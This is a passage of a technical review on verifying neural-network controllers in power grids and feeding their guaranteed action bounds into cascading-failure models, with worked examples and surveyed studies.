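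The learned sets closely enclosed the sets computed from the full physical model in tests with droop control (a standard rule that ties each source's frequency to its power output) and with an added layer of coordination between sources. Although the neural model was trained only on small fluctuations, it also tracked simulated short circuits and disconnections well. This is encouraging evidence of its accuracy, but an error interval fitted to small fluctuations would not be guaranteed to hold during a fault.

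Here the neural network models part of the plant. An envelope for a neural controller doesn't need this kind of widening, because the analyst has the controller's exact weights, but the model of the surrounding grid may well need it.

### Bounding a network that dispatches generators

Giraud and colleagues used neural networks to choose generator settings from the demand at each bus, on grids of 57 to 793 buses. They compared two network designs and found that what a network predicts affects which limits an analyst can check.

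In one design, a neural network predicts each generator's power and voltage. A separate solver then finds the voltages and currents in the rest of the grid by repeated approximation. Linear bounds can pass through the neural network but not through the solver, because the solver has no fixed formula.

The other design predicts the voltage at every bus, from which explicit formulas give everything else. The line currents, for example, are

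i = Y·v

where v contains the voltages and the matrix Y describes the lines. An analyst can therefore bound the current in every line over a whole range of demand. The current in one line depends only on the voltages at its two ends, so checking its limit involves just four of the network's outputs (two per voltage).

However, the network has many more outputs, which lengthens training and loosens the bounds. The predicted voltages may also imply a demand slightly different from what customers are using. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the grid.

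Ordinary training can penalize limit violations that occur on the training examples, for instance by the square of max(0, c − c_max), where c is a current, voltage or power and c_max is its limit. Giraud and colleagues add a penalty on the worst violation that linear bounds allow anywhere in the range of demand. This substantially reduced worst-case violations with little loss of accuracy.

They also report the first complete verification of all operating limits for large networks of this kind. Verification here means computing a guaranteed upper bound on each violation, and that bound may be above zero.

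Bounds on line currents would be useful in a cascade model, because overloaded lines are likely to trip. But these bounds apply to a steady state of one fixed grid. When a line trips, Y changes, and the analyst has to recompute the bounds. They also leave out the swings in frequency and power between one steady state and the next.

### Which links the studies join

The table shows which parts of the chain each study covers. It includes the four-area power network that Gates and colleagues analyzed.

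| Study | Neural network | Grid dynamics | Components | Trips or other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althoff | none | nonlinear | 5–6 generators | one plant, scheduled |
| El-Guindy and colleagues | none | nonlinear | 1–3 generators | one line, scheduled |
| Ajeyemi and colleagues | none | linear | 5 generators, 5 inverters | load changes only |
| Wooding and colleagues | none | linear, with limits on storage power | 3 areas | loss of 100 MW |
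| Zhou and colleagues | none | nonlinear | 4 microgrids | load, source and short circuit, scheduled |
| Zhou and Zhang | model of one microgrid | nonlinear | 4 microgrids | short circuit, scheduled |
| Giraud and colleagues | dispatch of generators | none | 57–793 buses | none |
| Gates and colleagues | controller in each area | linear | 4 areas | none |

Of the eight studies, only Gates and colleagues bound neural controllers acting on a grid that changes over time, and only for three steps with no trips. The studies that include trips either have no neural network or use one to model part of the plant. None passes a neural controller's envelope to a cascade simulation, and none provides direct evidence about water, gas or traffic networks.

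## How can the bounds be passed to a cascade model?

A cascade model works in rounds. In each round, it computes the flow on every line and removes the overloaded ones, and it stops when no more lines fail. To include a neural controller, the model needs the controller's action in every round. Current simulations find this action by running the controller at one simulated state.

*Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (Liu and Tian, 2026) tests such a controller in the grid simulator Grid2Op. After an outage of one or two lines, the controller lists the permitted actions: do nothing, shift output between generators, or reconnect a line. A neural network predicts the next five steps for each action. The controller takes the action with the lowest predicted risk, observes the result and chooses again. Cascades occurred in 51.1%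 of runs without control, 7.8% with the controller, and 6.7% with a reference method based on the simulator itself.

These results suggest that learned controllers can stop many cascades. But each run follows one state and one sequence of actions, so the results can't rule out a cascade from a slightly different state. With an envelope, the cascade model would pass in a region of states and get back a set of actions. Most of the components needed for this have been published, but the combinations described below are only proposals.

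### What the two models exchange

The region has to cover every quantity the controller measures, but most cascade models track only a few of them. Many use the DC power-flow model, a linear approximation of an alternating-current grid. This model assumes that voltages stay near their normal values, lines lose no power, and the voltage angles at neighboring nodes differ only slightly (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025, *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation*). It does not include frequency, reactive power or battery charge. It can supply at most one of the battery controller's six inputs, the power imbalance, so the analyst has to choose ranges for the other five. If those ranges are wide enough to be safe, the envelope may be wide too.

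A round also has no fixed length. A battery may act many times before an overloaded line overheats, so the region must include every state the controller could measure during the round.

The simplest of several ways to pass the bounds is a table of output boxes. A tool divides the state space into cells in advance and stores a range of actions for each cell. The cascade model then finds every cell that its region touches and takes the union of their ranges. Suppose the invented battery has cells 0.1 Hz wide and the cascade model submits a frequency deviation between −0.12 and −0.05 Hz. This region touches the two cells that span −0.2 to 0 Hz, so the bounds are −8.5 to 0.5 MW. Looking up a table is fast, but with six inputs, each divided into ten segments, the table needs a million cells.

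Linear bounds that depend on the state need far less storage. For a network with six inputs, a lower and an upper function take 14 numbers per region. For the same query, the battery's band gives −5.3 to −1.5 MW, so the battery must be discharging. The cascade model can also insert the two functions into its equations, which keeps the action's dependence on the state.

A contract could state that the battery draws between −8.5 and 8.5 MW as long as the frequency deviation stays within ±0.2 Hz and the other inputs stay within given ranges. A contract suits rounds of unknown length because it covers every measurement that meets the condition. The battery's owner could publish it without revealing the network's weights. But the cascade model has to check the condition in every round. If it can't confirm that the condition holds, it can still use the actuator limits, which hold in any state.

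Liu and Tian's controller chooses from a list, so its envelope would be the set of actions it might choose somewhere in the region. To exclude an action, a tool would have to prove that some other action always ranks above it. The controller ranks actions first by whether the network predicts a collapse, then by whether it predicts a cascade, and then by the highest line loading. A small change in the state could reverse the first comparison and switch the controller to a completely different action.

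### The DC power-flow cascade

Soltan, Mazauric and Zussman (2014), in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids*, describe a standard cascade algorithm. Each node u has a net power supply pᵤ (negative for demand) and a phase angle θᵤ. Each line has a reactance x, which measures how strongly it opposes alternating current. The flows f satisfy two sets of equations:

Σᵥ fᵤᵥ = pᵤ for every node u

θᵤ − θᵥ = xᵤᵥ·fᵤᵥ for every line between nodes u and v

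The first set says that power into each node equals power out. The second makes the power divide among parallel routes according to their reactances, whatever the lines' limits. After some initial failure, the algorithm does the following:

1. Remove the failed lines.
2. In each connected part of the grid, adjust total demand to equal total supply.
3. Solve the equations for the new flows.
4. Find every line whose flow exceeds its limit. If there are none, stop. Otherwise, return to step 1.

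For example, suppose 90 MW flows between two nodes over parallel lines with reactances of 1 and 2. The first line carries 60 MW and the second 30 MW. If the first line fails, the second carries all 90 MW, and it fails too if its limit is 80 MW. Soltan and colleagues measure the damage by the yield, the share of the original demand that the grid still serves when the cascade ends.

Solving the equations from scratch takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. Soltan and colleagues show how to update the previous solution when a line fails, which takes time proportional to the square of that number. This saving would matter for envelopes because they may require the model to simulate many versions of the same cascade.

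The published algorithm contains no controllers. They would naturally enter at step 2, because their actions change supply and demand.

### How far can a line's flow move?

The equations are linear, so on a fixed grid the flow on a line is

f = f₀ + Σᵢ sᵢ·dᵢ

where f₀ is the nominal flow, dᵢ is the extra power that controller i injects, and sᵢ is the line's sensitivity to that injection. A sensitivity of 0.5 means that each extra megawatt adds 0.5 MW to the flow.

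The sensitivity depends on which generators compensate for the extra power, so an analyst has to specify how they compensate before computing any range. In an example from *Optimizing Flexibility in Power Systems by Maximizing the Region of Manageable Uncertainties* (2024), two generators always adjust by equal amounts. Suppose that sending 1 MW from a battery to a reference node adds 0.7 MW to the line's flow, and that sending 1 MW from each generator to the same node would add 0.1 and 0.3 MW respectively. If the battery injects 1 MW and each generator cuts its output by 0.5 MW, the flow rises by 0.7 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.5 MW.

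If dᵢ can take any value between −rᵢ and rᵢ, controller i can move the flow by up to |sᵢ|·rᵢ in either direction. As in interval propagation, these effects add up, so the range is

f₀ − Σᵢ |sᵢ|·rᵢ ≤ f ≤ f₀ + Σᵢ |sᵢ|·rᵢ

This range is exact if the controllers act independently. *Prescribed Robustness in Optimal Power Flow* (2023) uses the same sum, in which each half-width is multiplied by the absolute value of its coefficient, to keep a grid within its limits when power injections are uncertain.

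Suppose that a line has a limit of 100 MW and a nominal flow of 88 MW. Three controllers can each inject or draw up to 10 MW, and the line's sensitivities to them are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. The half-width of the flow range is

(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) × 10 = 10 MW

so the flow lies between 78 and 98 MW and the line cannot trip. If excess width makes each envelope 30% wider, to ±13 MW, the computed range is 75 to 101 MW and a trip becomes possible. The true actions haven't changed. The analyst can tolerate envelopes of up to ±12 MW before this false alarm appears.

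Separate boxes also lose the correlation between controllers. If one shared signal makes all three inject the same amount, their effects partly cancel:

88 + (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2) × 13 = 95.8 MW

Even the wider envelopes then rule out a trip. Real controllers may not match exactly, but linear bounds can account for the differences. If each action stays within 0.5 MW of a shared signal that ranges over ±12.5 MW, the largest flow is 88 + 0.6 × 12.5 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 96 MW.

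These calculations should be fast enough for large grids. Tekeler and colleagues wrote the DC equations as a computation that α,β-CROWN could analyze, then used its interval method on test grids with up to 8,316 nodes. They let generation and demand vary over their permitted ranges and computed an upper bound on the market's economic surplus, after penalties for overloaded lines. The largest case included 6,289 single-line outages, and mean runtimes reached 23.8 seconds. On grids of up to 617 nodes, which were small enough to solve exactly, the gap between the bound and the true optimum averaged below 4% and was 23% at most. The calculation did not include neural controllers. It started each outage from the intact grid and stopped before any further lines could trip.

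### Certain and possible failures

Once the cascade model has a range for each line's flow, it can sort the lines into three groups. A line stays in service if its whole range is within the limit, is certain to fail if the whole range is beyond the limit, and may fail if the range crosses the limit. A range that is wider than necessary can move a line into the third group, but it can't wrongly place a line in either of the first two.

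The model removes every line that is certain to fail. For each possible failure, it follows two branches, one where the line trips and one where it doesn't. Each branch has its own grid, so the model must recompute the nominal flows and sensitivities and query each controller again. At the end, a line that fails in every branch is a certain failure for the whole cascade, and a line that fails in only some branches is a possible one. The lowest yield in any branch is a sound lower limit on the demand served if the envelopes are sound and the real grid follows the DC model.

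The number of branches grows quickly. Three possible failures give 2³ = 8 combinations, so if every branch has three more possible failures in each round, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 branches after four rounds. The New England test grid has 46 lines, so about 7 × 10¹³ different sets of lines could be out of service.

Some branches contradict themselves, and the model can discard them. In the three-controller example with ±13 MW envelopes, the line trips only if

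0.5·d₁ + 0.3·d₂ − 0.2·d₃ > 12

This requires the first controller to inject more than 11 MW and the second more than 9.6 MW, while the third draws more than 8 MW. If another line can trip only when the first controller draws power, the two lines can't trip together in that round. The model can store such inequalities with each branch, but it must then solve a linear program instead of computing a sum.

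Odunlami, Netto and Susuki review the mathematics of this kind of branching in *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems* (2025). In a hybrid system, the state changes smoothly between jumps, which happen when, for example, a relay opens a line. Ordinary models give one next state for each jump. A set-valued model uses x⁺ ∈ G(x), where the next state x⁺ can be any member of the set G(x). Odunlami and colleagues recommend this form for ambiguous switching and delayed controls, but note that power-system researchers have explored it relatively little.

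### When two runs are enough

For some cascades, a model can skip the branches and run only the best and worst cases. Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2015), in *Towards an Algebra for Cascade Effects*, study systems with this property. Write a ≤ b if state b is at least as bad as state a, and let F(a) be the final state of a cascade that starts from a. They require three conditions:

- a ≤ F(a), so a cascade never improves the state.
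- If a ≤ b, then F(a) ≤ F(b), so a worse start never leads to a better end.
- F(F(a)) = F(a), so the final state is a fixed point: running the cascade again changes nothing.

A threshold model meets these conditions. Each component fails once a given number of its neighbors have failed, and it never recovers. Suppose one run starts with a set A of failed components and another with a larger set B that contains A. Any component with enough failed neighbors to fail in the first run has at least as many in the second, so the second set of failures contains the first after one round, and likewise after every later round. Since there are finitely many components, both runs eventually stop, and every component that fails in the first run also fails in the second.

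Suppose an envelope shows that two of ten components certainly fail at the start and three others may fail. Two runs bound the results for all eight possible starting sets. Starting with only the two certain failures gives the components that fail in every case, and starting with all five gives every component that could fail.

A neural controller can break this ordering even if the rest of the system preserves it. If a battery responds more strongly in a worse state, that state may end up better than a milder one. The analyst can avoid this by holding the controller at the most harmful action in its envelope throughout one run and at the least harmful action in the other. This restores the guarantee if the envelope covers every state in the cascade and a more harmful action never improves the outcome, but it again treats the controller as an adversary.

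Gas networks have an ordering of this kind. *Monotonicity Properties of Physical Network Flows and Application to Robust Optimal Allocation* (Misra, Vuffray and Zlotnik, 2020) proves that, under its conditions, injecting more gas cannot reduce the gas density anywhere in the network. Pressure rises with density, so an analyst can check pressure limits by setting every uncertain withdrawal first to its maximum and then to its minimum. If a neural network controlled the withdrawals, the ends of its envelope would be these maximum and minimum values.

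The proof covers steady flows and slow changes but leaves out the inertia of the gas. In simulations by Misra and colleagues, the ordering held when conditions changed slowly but not when they changed fast. Misra and colleagues describe the equations for water networks as very similar, except that the density is constant, and note that sudden changes in water networks can cause pressure surges known as water hammer. Two runs may therefore be enough for a gradual loss of supply, but not necessarily for a valve that closes suddenly.

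### Why two runs can miss a blackout

This ordering does not hold for power-flow cascades. In a hypothetical grid, a power plant at S supplies a city at T through six lines and two intermediate nodes, A and B. The city normally draws 147 MW.

| Lines | Reactance | Limit (MW) | Flow on each line (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S–T | 2 | 70 | 70.8 |
| S–A and B–T | 1 | 80 | 54.4 |
| S–B and A–T | 4 | 80 | 21.8 |
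| A–B | 1 | 33 | 32.7 |

A battery in the city has a behavior envelope of ±3 MW. The table shows the cascade algorithm's results for three actions in that range, assuming the plant supplies whatever the city and battery draw.

| Battery | Total draw at T (MW) | First trips | Next round | Demand served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharges at 3 MW | 144 | none | – | all |
| Idle | 147 | S–T | S–A, B–T and A–B trip | none |
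| Charges at 3 MW | 150 | S–T and A–B | no more trips | all |

Both ends of the envelope leave the city fully supplied, but an idle battery leads to a blackout. When S–T trips alone, much of its power takes the low-reactance route from S through A and B to T. S–A and B–T then carry 105 MW each, above their 80 MW limits. If A–B trips at the same time, the power divides equally between the two remaining routes, and each of their four lines carries 75 MW.

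Following both the certain and the possible failures would reveal the blackout. Over the whole envelope, the flow on S–T ranges from 69.3 to 72.2 MW and the flow on A–B from 32.0 to 33.3 MW, so both trips are possible. In one branch, S–T trips alone and the city loses power.

The result also depends on the timing of the trips. If the battery is charging and the lines trip one at a time, the city keeps its supply when A–B trips first or immediately after S–T, but loses it when S–A or B–T trips immediately after S–T. A sound model would have to cover every trip order that the real relays allow.

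The invented grid is an instance of a general result. Soltan and colleagues prove that, even when a grid stays connected, the failure of one line can leave no demand served while the failure of that line and others leaves all demand served. *Power Grid Vulnerability to Geographically Correlated Failures* (2012) had already proved that a larger initial failure can do less damage, using an example in which the extra failures split the grid. This effect can help operators, and *Optimizing Flexibility in Power Systems by Maximizing the Region of Manageable Uncertainties* includes opening a line among an operator's possible actions.

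Soltan and colleagues also prove that for any positive number ε, however small, there is a grid in which the failure of one line causes no others, but the same failure makes every line fail if one line's limit or reactance is lower by ε. In the invented grid, S–T reaches its limit when the city and battery draw 145.38 MW in total. Nothing trips at that level, but slightly more leads to a blackout. An envelope that is slightly too wide, or a small error in the grid's data, can therefore make a harmless event look like a possible total loss.

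The model can't safely restrict its branches to the area around the first failure either. In other examples from Soltan and colleagues, consecutive failures occur arbitrarily far apart, and a single failure spreads one line at a time until no lines remain.

### How hard is it to find the worst case?

Branching would be less of a problem if an algorithm could go straight to the worst outcome. Soltan and colleagues prove that this is unlikely to be possible in general. Two of the questions they study are NP-complete:

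- Can the failure of at most k lines reduce the yield to a given level or below?
- Can some set of initial failures cause a cascade of at least t rounds?

For a third problem, finding the greatest distance between consecutive failures, they show that no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the true one, unless all NP-complete problems have fast algorithms.

These theorems concern the choice of which lines fail first, not the choice of controllers' actions within their envelopes. The two problems seem similar when each controller's action can determine whether a different line trips, so a fast method for every grid and every set of envelopes seems unlikely. This is an inference, not a published theorem. Like the hardness results for neural networks, it would apply to the worst case, so a grid with few possible failures may still be easy to analyze.

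An analyst who can't follow every branch can start with the most dangerous ones. Soltan and colleagues rank lines by their flow multiplied by the electrical resistance between their ends, counting every route between those ends. In simulations, removing the highest-ranked lines usually did more damage than removing random ones. On small grids with one initial failure, the ranking found the worst line in two of the four types of network tested. Exploring branches in this order could find serious cascades sooner, but the analyst still has to run the remaining branches to rule out a worse cascade.

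### Alternatives to following every branch

Other methods take less computation or give a different kind of answer. The table shows which guarantees each method keeps under the grid model's assumptions.

| Method | Can it prove that a cascade cannot happen? | Can it prove that one can happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Following every branch | yes | not alone, because excess width can create false branches |
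| Sampling | no | yes, if the actions come from the network itself |
| Robust neighborhoods | yes, close to each simulated run | yes, if the simulated run contains one |
| Interval probabilities | only if the upper probability is zero | only if the lower probability is above zero |

An analyst can sample actions from the envelope and run one cascade for each. This is easy to add to an existing simulator, but the controller may never take some of the sampled actions, so the cascades they cause may be false alarms. Sampling states and running the neural network itself on each one avoids these false alarms.

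Either kind of sampling can miss harmful actions that occupy a very small part of the envelope. In the invented grid, the blackout occurs when the total draw is between 145.4 and 148.5 MW, about half of the range, so a few samples would find it. If the limit on A–B were 32.31 MW instead of 33 MW, A–B would trip almost as soon as S–T did. The harmful range would then be only 0.01 MW wide, and 100 uniform samples would miss it about 84% of the time.

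Probability theory can help choose the samples. *Emergent failures and cascades in power grids* (2017) calculates the most likely pattern of power injections that would overload a given line when random fluctuations are small. If the fluctuations are independent, normally distributed and equally large at every controller, the pattern is proportional to the line's sensitivities. For the earlier line with sensitivities of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, the first two controllers inject power and the third draws it. Sampling near this pattern should find overloads sooner.

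### Proofs around simulated runs

A robust neighborhood is a set of starting conditions around one simulated run that all provably lead to the same sequence of events and meet the same safety requirement. Xu, Julius and Chow (2018), in *Robust Testing of Cascading Failure Mitigations*, compute such neighborhoods for detailed grid models that include generator motion and relays. In simplified form, their method works as follows:

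1. Simulate one run, with guaranteed bounds on the numerical error.
2. Choose a radius around the starting state and bound how far any nearby run can move away from the simulated one.
3. Check that every run within these bounds causes the same relay events and avoids the unsafe states.
4. If the check fails, reduce the radius by a quarter and repeat.

They applied this to a three-machine model of the 2003 blackout in Italy. With the two main generators at 1,800 and 1,200 MW, three lines opened within 0.8 seconds of the initial fault. Moving 40 MW of output from the first generator to the second prevented the cascade in simulation. Using the neighborhood, they proved that the cascade would also be prevented in the model for outputs within 0.02 MW of the new values, if every other starting value was exactly as simulated.

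With a stricter safety requirement, which limited how long a second line could stay overloaded, the researchers could leave that line's relay out of the model. They had to shift much more generation to meet the requirement, bringing the first generator to 1,380 MW, but the proven range grew to ±0.54 MW. They also tested battery-like storage that reacts after the first line trips. In one case, the proof held for storage that changed its power at 400 ± 1.04 MW per second.

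On the 39-bus New England grid, the proven range for one generator was 360 MW ± 1 kW, and each test took about five seconds. If every test proved a range this wide, covering ±10 MW for one controller would take 10,000 tests, or about 14 hours. Three independent controllers would need 10¹² tests. The method is therefore better suited to confirming a planned response than to covering a wide envelope. Xu and colleagues include bounded disturbances in their equations, so a very narrow envelope could in principle be represented as one of these disturbances, but their study did not include a neural controller.

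### Probabilities instead of branches

Stochastic cascade models assign a probability to each possible failure. In *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (Nazari and Varmazyari, 2026), only overloaded lines can trip, and they trip one at a time. Each overloaded line receives a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/0.05))

where m is the amount by which its flow exceeds its limit. The model divides each weight by the sum of the weights, which gives the probability that each line is the next to fail. It then recomputes the DC flows. Multiplying the probabilities along a route gives the probability of that cascade, and weighting the load lost by these probabilities gives a measure of risk. Nazari and Varmazyari tested the model on the New England grid.

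The cascade model calculates failure probabilities from a single flow for each line. An analyst could instead enter the lowest and highest flows that the controllers' envelopes allow, which would give a range for each probability. Suppose line A is over its limit by between 0.05 and 0.10 units and line B by exactly 0.05. A's weight is then between 0.73 and 0.88 and B's is 0.73, so the probability that A fails next is between 50% and 55%. For lines that are certainly overloaded, a moderately wide envelope makes little difference to these probabilities.

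The range becomes much wider if a line may or may not be overloaded. If the flow on A could also be just below its limit, its probability of failing next could be zero, and the range becomes 0 to 55%. If A is the only line that might be overloaded, it either stays in service or is certain to fail next, however small the overload, because its weight is divided by itself. The line in the three-controller example, with a possible flow of 75 to 101 MW and a limit of 100 MW, would have a failure probability between 0 and 100%, which is no more informative than calling the failure possible. A model that allowed an overloaded line to stay in service for a while would give a narrower range.

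*Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (2008) replaces each probability with a lower and an upper bound, and gives rules for carrying these bounds through many steps to the final result. In its example of a system that fails when three of its components fail, the bounds widen as the component probabilities become less precise. If each of three steps in a cascade has a probability between 40% and 60%, the whole sequence has a probability between 6.4% and 21.6%, and the ratio of the upper bound to the lower grows from 1.5 to 3.4.

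These limits are sound only if the true probabilities lie within the assumed ranges at every step. An envelope can guarantee the range of a line's flow under the DC model, but it cannot guarantee the formula that turns an overload into a probability of failure. Nazari and Varmazyari suggest fitting that formula to outage records. This gives a statistical estimate, so the resulting probability range would not be sound in the way the envelope is.

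## When does the guarantee stop holding?

An envelope is sound only while its assumptions hold, and a cascade can break several of them within seconds. A cascade model can check some assumptions as it runs. It can cover others by widening the set of actions, if someone supplies a limit on the error. The modeler can only report the rest alongside the results.

| Assumption | What breaks it | Remedy |
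|---|---|---|
| The controller's inputs stay in the analyzed region | Frequency or voltage moves past the edge | Check in every round |
| The grid follows the equations behind a tube | A line trips | Check, then recompute the tube |
| Those equations describe the real grid | Wrong data or missing physics | State, or widen to fit measurements |
| The controller measures the true, current state | Sensor error and delay | Widen |
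| The network computes in exact arithmetic | Rounding | Widen |
| The deployed network is the one analyzed | Retraining or private weights | State, unless a filter enforces the bound |
| The action depends only on the current inputs | Memory, or messages from other controllers | Track the extra inputs, or widen to cover them |
| The action is a quantity on a scale | Commands such as opening a line | Use a set of possible commands |

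### Leaving the analyzed region

The invented battery's band, 40·Δf ± 0.5 MW, holds for frequency deviations within ±0.2 Hz. Suppose a cascade model calculates that the deviation is between −0.25 and −0.15 Hz. Above −0.2 Hz, the band gives −8.5 to −5.5 MW. Below it, only the actuator limits bound the output, so the range for the whole query is ±10 MW. The model can keep the narrower range where it holds by splitting the query at −0.2 Hz and following a separate branch for each part.

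The check has to cover every moment at which the controller takes a measurement, not just the end of a round. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) solves a similar timing problem for a monitor on a real system. Every ε seconds, the monitor observes the system, computes a region containing every state the system could soon reach, and checks that a safety proof holds throughout that region. If a protective response takes h seconds, the region has to cover the next 2ε + h seconds, and each calculation has to finish in less than ε seconds. One ε allows for the calculation and the other for the wait until the next result. With ε = 0.1 and h = 0.5, the region covers the next 0.7 seconds. The monitor needs a sound bound on where the system could go, but not the network's weights.

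Checking only the states a system approaches can take far less work than checking every state in advance. A check along a single trajectory might need about 100 points, compared with a trillion for a grid over six variables. A cascade model could likewise analyze a new region when the state enters it. In Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, α,β-CROWN bounded a network with two hidden layers of 128 units over a grid of a million states in 17 seconds. Analyzing one more region might therefore add little time, if the modeler has the network's weights.

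Some systems also have a backup controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the classical Simplex design, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a monitor detects that the learned one can no longer meet the safety conditions. For a battery built this way, the cascade model can use the backup's formula outside the analyzed region. If the backup draws 20 MW per hertz of deviation, the action at −0.25 Hz is −5 MW, a single value instead of the range ±10 MW. Near the boundary, a sensor error could delay the switch, so the envelope there has to include both controllers' actions.

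Even the actuator limits can stop holding if protective equipment disconnects the device. A disconnected battery delivers zero power, which is within its ±10 MW limits but outside the band at −0.2 Hz. For a generator that produces at least 50 MW whenever it runs, zero is outside the actuator limits too. A model that allows for disconnection has to add zero to the set of possible outputs.

### After a line trips

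*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise methods, which need no model of the environment, from multi-step methods, which need one. An envelope is a step-wise bound and a tube is a multi-step bound, so only the tube depends on the equations that a line trip changes.

Suppose a trip leaves the battery on an island with a sixth of the original inertia. Each megawatt now moves the frequency by 0.06 Hz per step instead of 0.01 Hz. From a deviation of −0.2 Hz, the battery discharges at 7.5 to 8.5 MW, and the next deviation is between 0.25 and 0.31 Hz. This exceeds the old tube's limit of 0.125 Hz, so the tube is wrong. The envelope was correct for that step, but the frequency is now outside the region where it applies.

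After a trip, an envelope still holds only if it covers the controller's new inputs. Some controllers take the list of lines in service as an input. For these, the analyst must include the new list in the input region or compute another envelope.

Simulating the model reveals these trips, but it cannot reveal that the model's equations are wrong. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) found that the simulator supplied for training in a highway-driving problem did not match the written specification. They tried to fix the inconsistencies and still found numerous unsafe decisions by the trained networks. A small modeling choice can also reverse a verdict, as holding the action between measurements did for the single pendulum. An analyst can widen a grid model until it conforms to measurements, but this covers only errors no larger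 than those in the recordings.

### Sensor error and delay

Lin and colleagues studied controllers that act on an estimate of the state, which can differ from the true state by any error within a fixed limit. For each true state, their method bounds the controller's action over every estimate the limit allows. It then assigns the state a value, the smallest margin from failure that any sequence of errors and actions within these bounds could produce. A positive value means the system stays safe over the chosen horizon. The method calculates these values backward in time on a grid of states, an approach known as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

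The method was tested on a camera-guided taxiing aircraft like the one that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues studied. A simple formula turned the neural network's estimates of position and heading into steering, and the aircraft had to stay within 10 meters of the centerline for 20 seconds. The method proved that it would, for error limits that covered up to 99.68% of the errors observed on test images. At 99.7%, the original steering formula was no longer safe, but versions with different gains were. The proof assumes that errors never exceed the limits, although some errors on the test images did.

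In another experiment, a rover drove in the dark while the limit on its position error grew by 0.1 meters per second along each axis. Turning on its lights reset the error to zero. The researchers first tested a planning-based controller whose actions they could list exactly. Simulating 10,000 random trajectories from each grid state missed many unsafe states that the method found. The researchers also used the results to choose when a neural controller should turn on the lights.

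On a simplified rover problem, Lin and colleagues compared the method with NNV, which moves sets forward step by step. NNV's set of possibly unsafe states was 1.9 times as large over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds, partly because of the wrapping effect. Storing a value at each grid point avoids that effect, but would be impractical with six state variables. The grid solution is also an approximation, so a strictly sound result needs a bound on its numerical error.

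The battery's band can be widened to cover sensor error. If the frequency measurement can be off by 0.02 Hz, the action can shift by 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 MW, so the band becomes 40·Δf ± 1.3 MW. Delay widens it further. If the frequency changes by at most 1 Hz per second and a measurement is up to 0.1 seconds old, the measurement can be off by another 0.1 Hz. The band is then 40·Δf ± 5.3 MW, more than ten times its original width. This wider band applies only while the true deviation is within ±0.08 Hz, because beyond that the measured value could leave the analyzed region.

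The proof by Prebet and colleagues allows the car's reaction time to vary as long as it stays below a stated maximum. But someone has to guarantee that maximum, and a cascade could push the reaction time past it by damaging a sensor or cutting a communication link. After such a loss, the error limit could grow with the time since the last reliable measurement, as the rover experiment suggests.

### Rounding

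The bounding methods usually treat a network as a formula in exact arithmetic, but computers round the results of most operations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) distinguishes rounding in the verifier from rounding in the deployed network. A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, but this doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a sound bound on the exact network need not contain the deployed network's output.

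One reason is that the result of a sum can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts first. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

Interval propagation relies on activation functions that never decrease, a property that rounding can also break. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of softsign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value falls by about 0.00000006 when x rises from 15 to a slightly larger number.

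An error of that size hardly matters for a battery's power, but later layers can magnify it. Murray bounds the total effect with a recurrence of the same form as the one for excess width:

D(k) = α(k)·D(k−1) + β(k)

Here D(k) bounds the deviation from exact arithmetic after layer k. α(k) is the most the layer can magnify an existing error, and β(k) is the rounding error the layer adds, which grows with the number of inputs and the size of their values. The bound holds whatever order the terms are added in. An analyst could compute a similar bound for a controller's output and widen the envelope by that amount on each side.

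Murray tested six networks that classify images or physics data. In 32-bit arithmetic, accounting for rounding reduced the share of inputs with a guarantee by 0.2 to 6 percentage points on five of them and by 27 points on the sixth. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method could not guarantee anything. It covers ReLU networks but not those with sigmoid or tanh units, whose own calculations involve rounding.

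Widening the envelope is probably more practical for now than analyzing the controller's software directly. Direct analysis would make a separate rounding bound unnecessary, but current tools are not reliable enough. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 neural-network programs written in C. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and an incorrect answer for 3%.

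### Private or changing weights

A battery's owner may refuse to publish the network's weights, or may retrain the network after the analysis. The owner could publish an envelope instead of the weights, but the modeler would have to trust that it was computed for the version in use. An auditor could check this with a digital fingerprint of the weights. Querying the network at many states gives only an inner estimate of its range, which may miss more extreme outputs.

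A filter on the output can provide a sound bound without any analysis of the network. Prebet and colleagues use a formula derived from their safety proof to check each action before the car carries it out. If an action fails the check, a backup controller supplies another. The battery's owner could similarly install a filter that keeps the action within 2 MW of 40 times the measured deviation. The band 40·Δf ± 2 MW would then hold for any network, apart from sensor error and delay. The filter must work correctly, though, and a poorly chosen band could block useful actions.

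### Memory and other controllers

Some controllers remember past measurements. Suppose that a battery keeps a running average m of the frequency deviation and draws 40·m megawatts:

m(t) = 0.9·m(t−1) + 0.1·Δf(t)

If the deviation has always been within ±0.2 Hz, so has m. When the current deviation is −0.2 Hz, m can be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.16 and the action anywhere from −8 to 6.4 MW, so the current frequency alone no longer determines whether the battery charges or discharges.

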